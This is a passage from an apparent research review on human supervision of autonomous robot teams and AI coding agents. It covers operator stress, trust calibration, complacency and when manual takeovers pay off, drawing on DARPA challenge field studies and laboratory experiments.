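The operators rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher on NASA-TLX after the missions with steering. Their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly. They usually rated the course itself as harder when they could not steer, even though they had less to do. That fits with the remark that watching was more frustrating, since a blocked passage is harder to deal with when the operator isn't allowed to do anything about it.

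The frustration scale is harder to interpret. Robinson and colleagues report that frustration rose with steering, which seems to contradict the earlier remark, but the scale also covers stress.

The steering operators were also slower to handle reports. They took about 35 seconds longer to look at a new report, and then an average of 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds when they could not steer. Some delays were much longer. In Mission 1, a robot detected the survivor mannequin 43 seconds after the start, but the operator first looked at the report at 10:58 and submitted it at 13:50. In Mission 2, the delay for the same mannequin was less than three and a half minutes.

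A delay like this would matter a great deal to a real survivor, but the operator lost no points for it and may have sensibly chosen to get the robots moving first. The delay also came early in the run, when time was not yet short, so last-minute stress can't explain it.

The order of the missions may account for part of the gap. The steered run always came first, so by the second run the operator had just seen the course and knew where most of the objects were. A blurry helmet is easier to recognise if the operator saw a helmet in the same corner an hour earlier. This familiarity may also explain some of the drop in workload. The order matters less for the scores, because the robots' own exploration did not benefit from the operator's memory.

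### What the operators said about stress

Robinson and colleagues' evidence on stress comes from a ten-minute interview after each mission; they did not measure stress separately. Nearly every remark that mentions stress comes from the first operator, who said that stress rises when robots misbehave and probably makes performance worse. Unreliable equipment was especially stressful for an operator who also had to get the robots running.

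Stress from before a run also carried over into it. The first operator reported doing better after a calm start, and said that problems with the robots or the course built up stress because they delayed a team that was on a schedule. Helping to organise the experiment added to the burden. Trouble with the robots before Mission 5 put this operator in a worse mood than the day before. The operator felt more need to intervene during that run, but could not tell whether the mood or the harder course was the cause.

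The first operator also found shorter runs more stressful. That is plausible, since five minutes wasted by a robot is a sixth of a 30-minute run but only a twelfth of a 60-minute one. But the study can't isolate the effect of run length, because the hour-long runs took place in caves and the half-hour runs on an outdoor course, with different obstacles and numbers of objects to find.

Responsibility for the robots also affected the operator's stress. After Mission 2, the operator said that the safety observers relieved some of the worry and that monitoring the robots alone might have been more stressful. Real search teams would not usually have someone walking behind every robot, so the missions were probably less stressful than the work they simulated.

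The second operator talked more about having to choose which robot to help. On the joystick, the operator said, "you can't do anything else", and other things that need attention stay at the back of the mind. If one vehicle needed help through a door while another needed driving up a hill, one had to wait. The operator preferred to help whichever robot could go back to working by itself after about ten seconds. Asked what prompted a switch from autonomy to the joystick, the operator answered "panic", along with knowing that there were still objects to find and seeing that a robot obviously could not manage something.

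These remarks come from experienced people describing their own work, so they are good evidence of how the work felt but weaker evidence about performance. The claim that stress makes an operator perform worse came after Mission 10, in which the operator was not allowed to steer, so it must be based more on general experience than on that run. In Mission 5, despite the bad mood, the first operator found 14 of the 16 objects, one fewer than in each of their other two steered missions.

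### From a fault to a hasty takeover

Together, the remarks suggest a loop. A robot develops a fault, and the operator takes a while to notice. Part of the course goes unsearched, and less time remains. The operator feels under pressure and takes the joystick because it is faster than waiting for the software. Meanwhile, nobody is directing the other robots or reading their reports, which causes more delays, and the rushed takeover may cause a new fault.

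Mission 7 comes closest to this pattern. The legged robot detected a drill at 11:56, and the second operator looked at the report at 17:48. At around 19 or 20 minutes, the robot fell into a ditch and was out for the rest of the run. One of the tracked vehicles was making slow progress, and the operator, knowing that time was running out, took over with the joystick. The drill report went to the scoring computer at 27:18, more than 15 minutes after the robot had found the drill. The final object was reported with 20 seconds left.

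Some steps in the loop have better support than others. It is clear enough that faults cause delays. The second operator said that when a robot had a motor fault, the operator couldn't know until they got round to that robot and saw that it hadn't moved. Because the mission ends at a fixed time, a delay also leaves less time for everything else, whether or not the operator feels stressed about it.

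The evidence that pressure led operators to take over from the vehicles comes mainly from what the operators said. In Mission 5, the first operator saw a vehicle heading correctly towards a waypoint, decided it was too slow, and took over to drive it there as fast as possible. The operator didn't finish searching that section and suspected that the two missing objects were there. But the vehicle might have searched even less of the section on its own.

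The least certain step is whether takeovers under pressure do harm. The rollovers in the 2020 cave tests show that they can. After Mission 8, the second operator also thought that taking manual control at a difficult doorway, as in Mission 7, would probably have done more damage than leaving the robots alone. Yet Missions 7 and 8 both ended with 14 objects. The takeovers may have made up for the loss of the legged robot or achieved nothing.

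An earlier run by Team CERBERUS, the eventual winner of the Subterranean Challenge, appears to show the same loop. A software bug kept sending a legged robot home even when the supervisor had told it to continue exploring. *CERBERUS* (2022) reports that the supervisor steered more and more from about 38 minutes into the run, then gave up on autonomous exploration at 54 minutes and used only manual waypoints. A stressed person might do this, but so might a calm one who has worked out that the robot will keep turning back, and a reader can't tell which from a log of commands.

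### Operator errors in two robot challenges

CERBERUS, an international partnership of universities and companies, tied with Data61 at 23 points in the final and won because it had scored its last object earlier. In *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022) attribute mistakes by the team's operators to the pressure of competition, too little practice and having to work across several computers. For the final, the team put everything on one computer with two screens, and it had trained two people as supervisors over the preceding year.

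They compare these mistakes with operator errors at an earlier DARPA contest, the Robotics Challenge, whose final took place in 2015. The robots, most of them human-shaped, had to do jobs such as driving a vehicle, opening a door and turning a valve, while their operators worked remotely over a poor connection and against the clock. The comparison is useful because it shows that the problem occurred with very different machines. But both contests combined pressure with complicated controls and limited practice, so the comparison doesn't show how much pressure contributed to the mistakes.

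The winning run shows how an operator can become overloaded for reasons that have little to do with nerves. The team had set its gas detectors to report carbon dioxide at 1,500 parts per million, half the level DARPA specified, hoping to detect leaks from farther away. Between minutes 10 and 15, one robot sent 30 gas reports. The supervisor had to review them while directing the other robots, and scored no points between minutes 15 and 33.

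The controls made things worse because each time the supervisor switched to another robot, that robot first had to send its map or sensor data, which could take several seconds over a busy radio link. Tranzatto and colleagues concluded that the supervisor was overloaded. The team's robots carried eight radio relays but dropped only three, partly because the supervisor could not keep track of where to put them. During the last seven minutes, the supervisor dealt only with reports and gave the robots no new places to explore.

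This roughly fits Hockey's account of protecting the main task, since reports scored points and relays did not. But a sensible supervisor would also do this with seven minutes left, because a robot sent deep into the course might not get back into radio range in time. The team won, but the final score doesn't show how much stress harmed the supervisor's performance, if it did.

Intervention went quite differently for the University of Colorado's team. In *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, Biggie and Heckman report that two important interventions in the team's final run significantly increased the area explored. The interventions came at 3 and 22 minutes and together took 14 of the 60 minutes. In the first, the supervisor guided a robot through a narrow cave that the software had avoided because the robot might get stuck. In the second, the supervisor took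 a robot through fog because there might be a large area behind it.

Both times, the supervisor accepted a risk that the software was not designed to accept, and did so early enough to benefit from it. Minutes of intervention would therefore be a poor measure of stress, since they would make this run look worse than one in which an operator panicked for 30 seconds and rolled a vehicle over.

### Commanding about 100 robots

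A military research programme produced better measurements, though from only two people. DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme tested large groups of small drones and ground vehicles in mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied its last field exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Some of the robots were simulated. Two commanders, who had both helped to develop the system, took turns directing the group through a virtual-reality headset in shifts of one to three and a half hours. They usually did this by starting a prepared plan or assigning a job such as searching a building.

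The commanders wore a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A program used the signals from both to estimate workload every five seconds. It counted an estimate of 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commanders to rate their stress, fatigue and several kinds of workload from 1 to 7.

Adams and colleagues write that workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently". It did so in eight of the 12 recorded shifts, but only 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3%, were above the threshold. They found no underload. The commanders completed their missions, and Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots of different kinds, though this finding is about very autonomous robots. One commander felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose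 vehicles and the commander had to pick them one by one, knowing that a mistake might endanger colleagues in the launch area.

Stress and estimated workload often moved apart:

| Moment | Commander | Stress (1–7) | Estimated workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November, 10:20: visitors are watching | Second | 6 | 58.6 |
| 16 November, 10:43: visitors have left, commander is checking which robots still work | Second | 4 | 60.6 |
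| 17 November, 12:50: just after the longest overload of the exercise | Second | 2 | 44.2 |
| 18 November, 14:20: waiting for the other commander to start a plan | First | 5 | 36.4 |

The most stressful shift was on 16 November, when DARPA brought important visitors to watch. The commander rated stress at the maximum of 7 about 15 minutes before starting, with no robots to manage yet. During the first 35 minutes, 16% of the workload estimates were in the overload range, compared with about 5% after the visitors had left. The commander was busier while they watched because the team wanted to keep as many robots moving as possible, and started fixing traffic jams normally left to the robots.

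The next day, winds were strong and the radio network failed repeatedly. Between 12:44 and 12:48, estimated workload stayed in the overload range for four minutes and 15 seconds, averaging 65, but the commander rated stress at 2 both before and after. This makes sense in appraisal terms, because the big demonstration was over and a failure mattered less. It also suggests that malfunctioning equipment does not always cause much stress, although the ratings may have missed a brief peak. Less than an hour later, nobody asked for a stress rating when drones began falling from the sky, the commander had no up-to-date positions, and teammates were asking for the drones to return.

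The workload estimates also have problems. The program was trained on data from people supervising a single simulated aircraft. It had no measurement of visual workload, so Adams and colleagues filled in an average from a model. A faulty noise meter left more gaps in the data. The most important problem for a comparison with stress is that the program sometimes estimated very high physical workload when the commander was barely moving. Adams and colleagues think stress had raised the commander's heart rate and breathing. Some of the apparent overload on 16 November may therefore have been stress rather than workload.

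The study also does not show whether stress made the commanders worse at their job. The missions, the number of robots and the weather changed from shift to shift, and Adams and colleagues do not report a score that would allow a fair comparison.

### Inducing stress in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by creating the stress themselves. Sam, Natarajan and Gombolay tried this in *Stress and Performance in Human-Robot Space Teleoperation Tasks* with 20 people aged 18 to 29 from a university campus. They used a game controller to operate a robot arm in three tasks: docking a model satellite, folding a pair of jeans, and moving a metal rod along a winding slot without touching the sides. A buzzer sounded whenever the rod touched a side.

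Each participant did six five-minute rounds, each under a different condition. Two conditions were meant to be stressful. In one, participants heard a police siren at 80 decibels through headphones, and in the other they also answered arithmetic questions while it played. Three were meant to be calming, with breathing exercises, meditation or a Beethoven symphony before the round. The sixth added nothing to the task. After each round, participants filled in questionnaires on workload (NASA-TLX) and anxiety. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing and skin conductance.

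The conditions significantly changed reported stress only in the satellite task, where people felt more stressed with the siren and arithmetic than after breathing exercises or meditation. But Sam and colleagues found no significant link between stress and performance in that task. They found one in the slot task (p = 0.048), where the conditions had not significantly changed stress. So no single task showed both that the siren increased stress and that stress led to worse results.

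In the slot task, performance may also have affected anxiety, rather than the reverse. People rated their anxiety after finishing, and hearing the buzzer repeatedly could have made them anxious. With three tasks and many possible predictors, one result just under the usual cutoff of 0.05 could easily be chance. The study also set out to test the inverted U, but analysed performance with linear models, which can't detect a peak in the middle.

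The evidence that pressure affects manual skill is somewhat better. Sam and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Moorthy and colleagues in which background noise, mental arithmetic and time pressure each made people less dexterous and more prone to errors. This could apply to an operator with a joystick, but it is weaker evidence about the decisions that take up most of a supervisor's time, such as which robot to help or which report to believe. Mental arithmetic adds work as well as stress, so it could hurt performance simply by taking up attention.

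Sam and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed a new version of the experiment. Everyone would do only the slot task, after practising until their results levelled off. Some conditions would add work, such as a reaction-time test, and others would add only stress, such as noise or a financial penalty. This design is clearly better, but it would still test people driving a robot arm by hand.

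### Separating stress from faulty robots

The first operator claimed that misbehaving robots cause stress, which then harms performance. That may be right, but faulty robots would also lower a calm operator's score. Suppose that each fault lowers a team's score by two objects and raises the operator's stress rating by one point, and that stress itself does no harm. Each extra point of stress would then go with two fewer objects, even though calming the operator would not improve the score.

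A low score can also cause stress, and it is hard to tell from an interview after the run which came first. Interviewing more operators would help show whether the first operator's experience is typical, but they would have the same difficulty telling cause from effect.

To separate the effects of stress and faults, researchers would have to vary the two independently. In a simulator, they could make a robot fail at the same minute in half of the runs and work perfectly in the other half. Within each half, they could randomly assign some operators to do something stressful and unrelated beforehand, such as giving a speech to a critical panel, and others to read quietly. If stress itself harms performance, the stressed operators should do worse than the others even when the robot works perfectly. If stress matters mainly once something goes wrong, the difference between the two groups should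 be larger in the runs with faults. The experiment would also test whether stress from before a mission carries over into it.

The researchers could also use the simulator to test whether takeovers help. They could save a copy of the situation each time an operator took the joystick, then let the software continue from there without the operator. Running the software several times from each copy would give a range of likely results to compare with the operator's. They could then check whether takeovers near the end, or by more stressed operators, turned out worse than others. To test the remark about short runs, they could vary the length of the runs while keeping the number of objects per minute the same.

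Every operator should do each kind of run, in random order, on courses that are equally hard but not identical, so that nobody knows in advance where the objects are. Operators should rate their stress at set times during the run as well as afterwards. The number of operators needed depends on the size of the effect. If each person does both a calm and a stressed run, and the average difference between the two is half its standard deviation, about 34 operators would give an 80% chance of detecting it. There are not 34 experts on a system like Data61's, so most operators would have to be newly trained, and they might react to stress differently from someone who has done 100 runs.

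A simulated robot falling into a ditch is probably less worrying than a real one, so a smaller trial with real robots would still be worthwhile. Robinson and colleagues already had most of what such a trial needs. Their safety observers carried emergency stops and could have used them to halt a working robot at random times without telling the operator why.

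## Confidence in the system and in oneself

When a robot stops in front of a narrow doorway, the operator has to guess whether it will get through by itself and whether driving it by hand would work better. Trust is the operator's expectation that the system will do its task in an uncertain situation. Self-confidence is the operator's expectation of doing the task well by hand. In Lazarus and Folkman's terms, trust reduces the demands an operator expects to face, and self-confidence makes the operator feel more able to meet them, so either can lower stress, even when it is mistaken. A calm operator may have robots that are working well, or may not have noticed that one has stopped.

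### Trust, reliance and calibration

Reliance means leaving a task to the system. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because other factors also affect whether an operator relies on a system. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may rely on it without trusting it. When Bluey was out of radio contact in the Louisville cavern, Data61's operator had to leave everything to the robot, whether or not they trusted it.

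Calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. If a robot passes six doorways in ten, an operator who expects it to pass nine overtrusts it, and one who expects three distrusts it. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. If a robot passes 95% of wide doorways and 50% of narrow ones, an operator who expects 80% and 75% is roughly right on average but misjudges both kinds because their trust has poor resolution. Trust can also be specific to one function. For example, Data61's operator had good reason to trust the robots' driving more than their object reports.

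Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course and ran aground because the crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is some paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit.

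Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. People often use the word after accidents, such as the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian.

Trust, calibration, self-confidence, reliance and complacency can each change while the others stay the same. Suppose an operator expects a vehicle to cross nine in ten rubble piles unaided, and this is about right. A week of joystick practice raises the operator's self-confidence but doesn't affect the vehicle's performance or the operator's trust in it. Reliance doesn't change either, because the team forbids manual driving on rubble. Then a software update cuts the vehicle's success rate to six in ten. Nobody tells the operator, whose trust stays the same but is now badly calibrated. Later, object reports pile up and the operator stops glancing at the vehicle's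 camera. The operator has become more complacent, though trust and reliance haven't changed.

Reliance seems to be a poor measure of trust, though researchers have often used it as one. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between how much people said they trusted a system and how much they relied on it. The weighted average was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71.

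Trust was somewhat more closely related to monitoring. People who trusted a system more tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. But that average comes from three correlations in two studies with 41 people in total. It also doesn't show that the people with more trust looked too little, since a reliable system needs less watching.

### The pasteurisation plant

Researchers can better predict how much operators rely on automation if they measure operators' self-confidence as well as their trust in the system. John Lee and Neville Moray showed this in studies published in 1992 and 1994, using a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could use each of the plant's three automatic controllers or do its job by hand. Over many trials, Lee and Moray introduced faults, recorded how operators divided the work between automatic and manual control, and asked them to rate their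 trust in the controllers and their confidence in running the plant manually.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments. In the first, even a brief fault affected trust over several trials. In the second, operators' choices between automatic and manual control depended on both trust and self-confidence. The basic idea is to subtract self-confidence from trust. An operator who gives a controller 7 out of 10 for trust but rates their own manual control at 9 will tend to work by hand. Another who gives the controller only 5 but rates their own control at 3 will tend to leave it on automatic, despite trusting it less than the first operator does.

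Lee built a statistical model that followed people's ratings of trust and self-confidence from trial to trial and included each person's standing preference for manual or automatic control. The model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. Some of that is due to a preference for working by hand rather than to trust or self-confidence. A third experiment produced similar results with different faults, and people's preferences matched their general attitudes to automation. In a fourth experiment, operators checked controllers more often when they did not trust them.

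The subtraction may help explain an odd result in Patton's collection. Among 18 operators in Lee and Moray's 1992 work, those who trusted the automation more used it slightly less (correlations between −0.17 and −0.23). But those correlations compare different people, whereas Lee's model mainly describes changes in the same people over time. An operator can rely on a controller more when their trust in it rises and still rely on it less than a colleague who trusts it less.

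Patton ran three experiments, one on managing a warehouse and two on spotting hostile ships, to test again whether trust minus self-confidence predicts the use of automation. People with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. In the last experiment, the perceived difficulty of the task also influenced how much they used it. An overloaded operator might therefore hand more work to the robots without trusting them any more.

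In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) found that before severe accidents in a simulated plant, operators switched to manual control more readily than to automatic control. When a fault disabled automatic control, they switched to manual. But when a disturbance made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic, and some kept working by hand until the plant failed catastrophically. Effort can't explain this, because turning on the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command.

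Lee and Moray interpret this as a bias towards persisting with manual control. The same bias would be a problem for an operator of a robot team who has taken the joystick to get a vehicle through a gap. If the driving goes badly, the operator may need to hand control back, and the plant experiments suggest that people are slow to do that. The bias may not be as strong in experts, who have more experience of handing control back.

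### Complacency under steady reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported the best-known experiments on complacency in 1993. Participants did several tasks at once in a simplified flight simulator while automation monitored the engines for them. The automation sometimes failed to deal with a problem, and participants had to notice this and step in. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others.

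After about 20 minutes, people whose automation was steadily reliable were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues took this as the first evidence that complacency measurably affects performance. A likely reason is that people with steady automation stuck to one impression of it, while those with variable automation were repeatedly reminded that it could get worse.

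In another experiment, people who had only to monitor the automation detected failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was steady or variable. Steady reliability therefore seems to have affected how people divided their attention among competing tasks, rather than their ability to detect failures. This makes the result especially relevant to timed missions, where an operator may stop checking a robot that has been working well because three others need help.

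Missing a failure does not prove that someone was complacent, though. Suppose a robot gets into trouble about once an hour, and each look at its camera takes five seconds away from reading object reports. A sensible operator would look only occasionally and would notice some failures late. Before calling that complacency, researchers need to know how often the operator should have looked, which depends on how often the system fails, how serious a missed failure is and what else needs attention. The comparison between steady and variable automation shows that the pattern of reliability changes how people monitor, but it doesn't establish how much they should monitor.

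### When a takeover pays

Whether to intervene is easier to work out for a single decision. Suppose a robot approaching a doorway will get stuck with probability *p*, which would delay it by 10 minutes. Taking over prevents this but takes 2 minutes and carries a 5% risk of a rollover, which would add another 20 minutes.

Leaving the robot alone loses 10*p* minutes on average. Taking over loses 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 3 minutes. So a takeover saves time on average only if 10*p* is greater than 3, or *p* is greater than 0.30.

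Now suppose the operator believes that *p* is 0.40, but it is really 0.10. The operator expects to lose 4 minutes by waiting and 3 by taking over, so takes over. Waiting would actually lose only 1 minute on average, so taking over wastes an average of 2 minutes at each such doorway. The operator's reasoning is sound, but they trust the robot less than they should.

Some calibration errors do not matter. An operator who believes that *p* is 0.25 when it is 0.10 still leaves the robot alone and loses no time. An operator who believes that *p* is 0.10 when it is 0.40 also leaves the robot alone, but loses an average of 1 minute by not taking over.

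Misjudging one's own skill can do as much harm. If this operator rolls the vehicle in 20% of takeovers instead of 5%, a takeover takes 2 + 0.20 × 20 = 6 minutes on average, and saves time only if *p* is above 0.60. If the operator thinks there is no risk of a rollover, they will take over whenever *p* is above 0.20. They will then make the wrong choice whenever *p* is between 0.20 and 0.60, even with a perfect estimate of what the robot can do.

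The time lost when a robot gets stuck also depends on how soon the operator notices. If the operator is watching and can free a stuck robot with a loss of only 3 minutes, taking over in advance never saves time, because it takes 3 minutes even when the robot would have got through. Monitoring is therefore partly a substitute for intervening early.

In this example, an operator needs a stronger reason to take over near the end of a mission than earlier, which someone in a hurry might not expect. With 5 minutes left, a stuck robot or a rollover can waste at most 5 minutes. A takeover then loses an average of 2 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.25 minutes and waiting loses 5*p*, so taking over is better only if *p* is above 0.45. That would change if driving were faster than waiting, or if one last object lay just beyond the doorway. Data61's operators sometimes gave reasons like these for taking the joystick.

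### Learning to trust by watching

Operators don't usually know *p*, and intervening can stop them from finding out. An operator who takes over at every narrow doorway never sees how often the robot would have got through. If the takeover goes well, it seems to have been necessary. Distrust can therefore last for years even when the robot's performance doesn't justify it.

Robinson and colleagues' unsteered missions broke this cycle because the operators could only watch. In Mission 8, the second operator thought the robots had chosen routes that would leave them too little time to cover the course, but they covered it quickly. The operator concluded that it was best to "leave them be" unless there was a clear reason to intervene. After Mission 10, the first operator said the robots were "more capable than I gave them credit for", though probably less efficient than with some help. Robinson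 and colleagues report that both operators came to trust the robots more, and that the second suggested new operators begin by watching autonomous runs.

The second operator blamed a lack of such trust for rollovers during an earlier cave run, when operators took over manually. They were experienced drivers, so lack of practice alone doesn't explain the rollovers. But nobody knows how the software would have handled the same ground that day, and the second operator said it had improved a great deal in the six to 12 months before the experiment. The operators' trust may have grown partly because the robots had improved.

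The quality of trust gained by watching depends on which runs the operator happens to see. The first operator learned from Mission 6 that the robots could get stuck at a tight gap. Watching the runs together could improve resolution as well as raise trust, because they showed which places were hard for the robots. An operator who had watched only Missions 8 and 12 would have learned to leave the robots alone without learning where they might need help.

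Watching a robot also doesn't show why it did something. The first operator was relieved that a legged robot had not gone into a playground, where it would almost certainly have fallen, but called this lucky. The operator said they would have believed in the robot more if they had known that it sensed the danger and stayed away. A robot that recognises dangerous ground will probably avoid the next playground too, while one that avoided the first by chance may not.

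Even a few observations can correct a large error. Suppose an operator believes that *p*, the chance that a robot gets stuck at a doorway, is 0.40, then watches it approach ten equally difficult doorways without intervening. The robot has only about a 5% chance of getting stuck no more than once if *p* is 0.40, but a 74% chance if *p* is 0.10. An operator who sees one failure or none should therefore lower the estimate. This result is weaker evidence that *p* is below the 0.30 needed to justify a takeover, because a robot with *p* at exactly 0.30 would do as well about 15% of the time.

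Robinson and colleagues did not measure trust before and after the missions. Both operators worked closely with the robots, so they may have been inclined to praise them. The interviews show that watching changed what the operators said they would do, but they do not show how much it improved their later decisions. The second operator reported minimal involvement in Mission 11, but the robots scored just as well without any steering in Mission 12.

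### How experience affects the timing of interventions

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), a later study by researchers from the same organisation, tested how 27 people with different amounts of experience decide when to step in. Eleven were novices, 11 had intermediate experience and five were experienced users. They supervised a simulated tracked vehicle in four tunnels, using the same kind of map and controls as Data61's operators. In each tunnel, the robot eventually ran into trouble at a place the researchers had chosen, such as a narrow passage or a dead end. Participants could send it one waypoint whenever they thought it needed help.

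Everyone saw the same recording up to the moment they intervened. Jiang and colleagues compared that moment with a baseline, the point at which the robot had been stuck at the chosen place for ten seconds. Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups, often in reaction to an obvious sign such as a robot stopping near a wall. Experienced users gave the robot more time to recover and intervened closer to the point of failure. One of them still thought afterwards that the robot might have corrected itself if they had waited longer.

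This looks like what the takeover calculation would predict if novices overestimate *p*, but nobody asked participants to estimate the probability that the robot would recover. Novices may also have thought it was their job to do something, or found it harder to tell when a robot was really stuck.

Waiting longer is not better in itself. To see whether the interventions helped, the researchers ran the simulation forward from each waypoint and measured the area the robot explored. The robot explored more after help from intermediate or experienced users than after help from novices or with no help. Novices' interventions made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone. But the interventions differed in more than timing. In one tunnel, novices and intermediate users sent the robot into a narrow passage that it could not manage, while experienced users directed it away from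 trouble. In another, the robot explored more by itself than with human help, because few participants noticed the one late mistake that needed correcting.

The experiment also changed the decision to intervene by allowing only one intervention in each tunnel. A real operator can make a small correction, see what happens and try again. Participants had a reason to save their waypoint, because using it ended the run. They also never saw what their waypoint had done, so a novice who intervened too early in the first tunnel got no evidence of this before the second.

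The statistics probably make the difference in timing look more certain than it is. The 27 participants each did four runs, giving 108 interventions. Jiang and colleagues report 96 residual degrees of freedom, which is 108 minus the 12 averages to be estimated (three groups in four tunnels). This suggests that they treated the interventions as independent. But someone who is cautious in one tunnel will probably be cautious in the next, so four runs by one person tell us less about a group than single runs by four people. A comparison of average timing between the groups should have 24 degrees of freedom, from 27 people minus three groups. The result might hold in that analysis, but with only five experienced users it would be less certain.

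On a scale from 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average, experienced users at 6.8 and intermediate users at 4.17. Novices were therefore about as confident as experienced users, although their interventions helped less. Jiang and colleagues suggest that intermediate users knew enough to recognise their limits. However, only 19 of the 27 participants answered the question, so it would be unwise to base a theory of how confidence develops on their answers. The published F value of 23.29 also doesn't match the published averages and spreads, which give a value of about 9, although that would still be statistically significant.

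### Confidence among people overseeing AI agents

If novices can be as confident as experts, raising operators' confidence is a doubtful goal for training or design. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (October 2026) make a stronger case against that goal in *Looks Fine to Me*, which used software agents instead of robots. They gave 36 people who knew some Python six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and the participant had to decide whether it was ready to hand over.

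In two tasks the code was correct. In two others it had an error that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two the code passed the check but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. The share they fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, but their confidence hardly changed between tasks. Participants handed over code with a silent defect 43 times, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not.

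These ratings may partly reflect when the researchers asked for them. Participants could keep working until they were satisfied, so someone who felt unsure might test the code again and give a rating only after the doubt had gone. The study's design would then make high confidence at handover almost certain. The five-point scale also left little room for differences near the top. But the same timing problem arises when a manager asks an employee "are you sure?" before approving an agent's work, and the manager would learn just as little from the answer.

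Most participants also checked the code before accepting it. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they went beyond the required check, for example by running an example or asking the agent to look for mistakes, but they often checked the wrong thing. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

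| Step reached | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Silent-defect tasks with usable results | 71 |
| Participant checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all of these steps. The largest drop-off came before participants had relevant evidence, but in five tasks they produced output that showed the defect and did not recognise it. Counting how often someone checks an agent's work would not reveal either problem.

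Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had fixed a defect than their confidence was. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing one person's work on different defects, since people who generally rated themselves higher were not more thorough than those who rated themselves lower. Participants also spent longer on the defects they dealt with (10.8 minutes) than on the others (5.8 minutes), but some of that time must have gone into repairing the code.

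After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence on these tasks went from 4.17 to 4.09, a difference that could easily be chance. More of their checks were relevant and they interpreted the evidence better, though they did not check more often. Some of the improvement may come from practice or from knowing that the tasks could contain traps.

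An obvious error may also have made people more careful for a short time. When a silent defect came directly after a task with an obvious error, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only one of 11. This resembles the 1993 result, in which people monitored better when they were regularly reminded that the automation could fail. But the 11 cases came from six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Overall, participants fixed 39% of silent defects before the obvious error and 40% after it. Dissanayake and colleagues call the short-lived effect suggestive.

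The study used small tasks with planted errors, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Professional programmers working on their own projects might catch more errors, or they might check less because they have hundreds of changes to approve. The detection rates are unlikely to carry over to other work, but the weak relationship between confidence and detection is more likely to, because people can feel sure after any check that finds nothing, even one that could not have revealed the error.

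### Better judgement or less checking

Confidence could lower an operator's stress in two ways. First, it might come with better judgement. An operator who knows that a robot nearly always frees itself from gravel, but never from a rail, can ignore the gravel and plan a route around the rail. The mission itself is then less demanding, with fewer surprises and needless takeovers. Second, a confident operator might simply check less. Looking at a camera takes effort and can reveal problems, so an operator who stops looking avoids the effort, and doesn't learn of a fault until it becomes too serious to miss.

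Good judgement and complacency could produce the same answers in an interview. The operators who watched Data61's robots said they would intervene less and trust the software more. That shows good judgement only if the robots are reliable enough to justify it; otherwise it shows complacency. Checking less can even be part of good judgement if the operator drops only the checks that aren't needed, since not worrying about a reliable robot leaves more time for reports from the others.

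None of these studies settles the question. Lee's operators looked less often at controllers they trusted, but his experiments did not test whether this made them less stressed. Parasuraman and colleagues measured missed failures without showing that complacent people felt calmer. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded workload ratings and signals from a sports watch, but the watch's readings did not reliably differ between the defects people fixed and those they missed.

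A simulator experiment could separate the two explanations by giving people either accurate or unjustified confidence. Before a mission, one group of newly trained operators would watch a representative set of robot runs, including failures at narrow doorways and successes at wide ones. A second group would see only the successes, and a third would see footage of the course without robots. The researchers would set in advance the robots' chance of getting stuck at each kind of doorway, and all three groups would then supervise the same robots.

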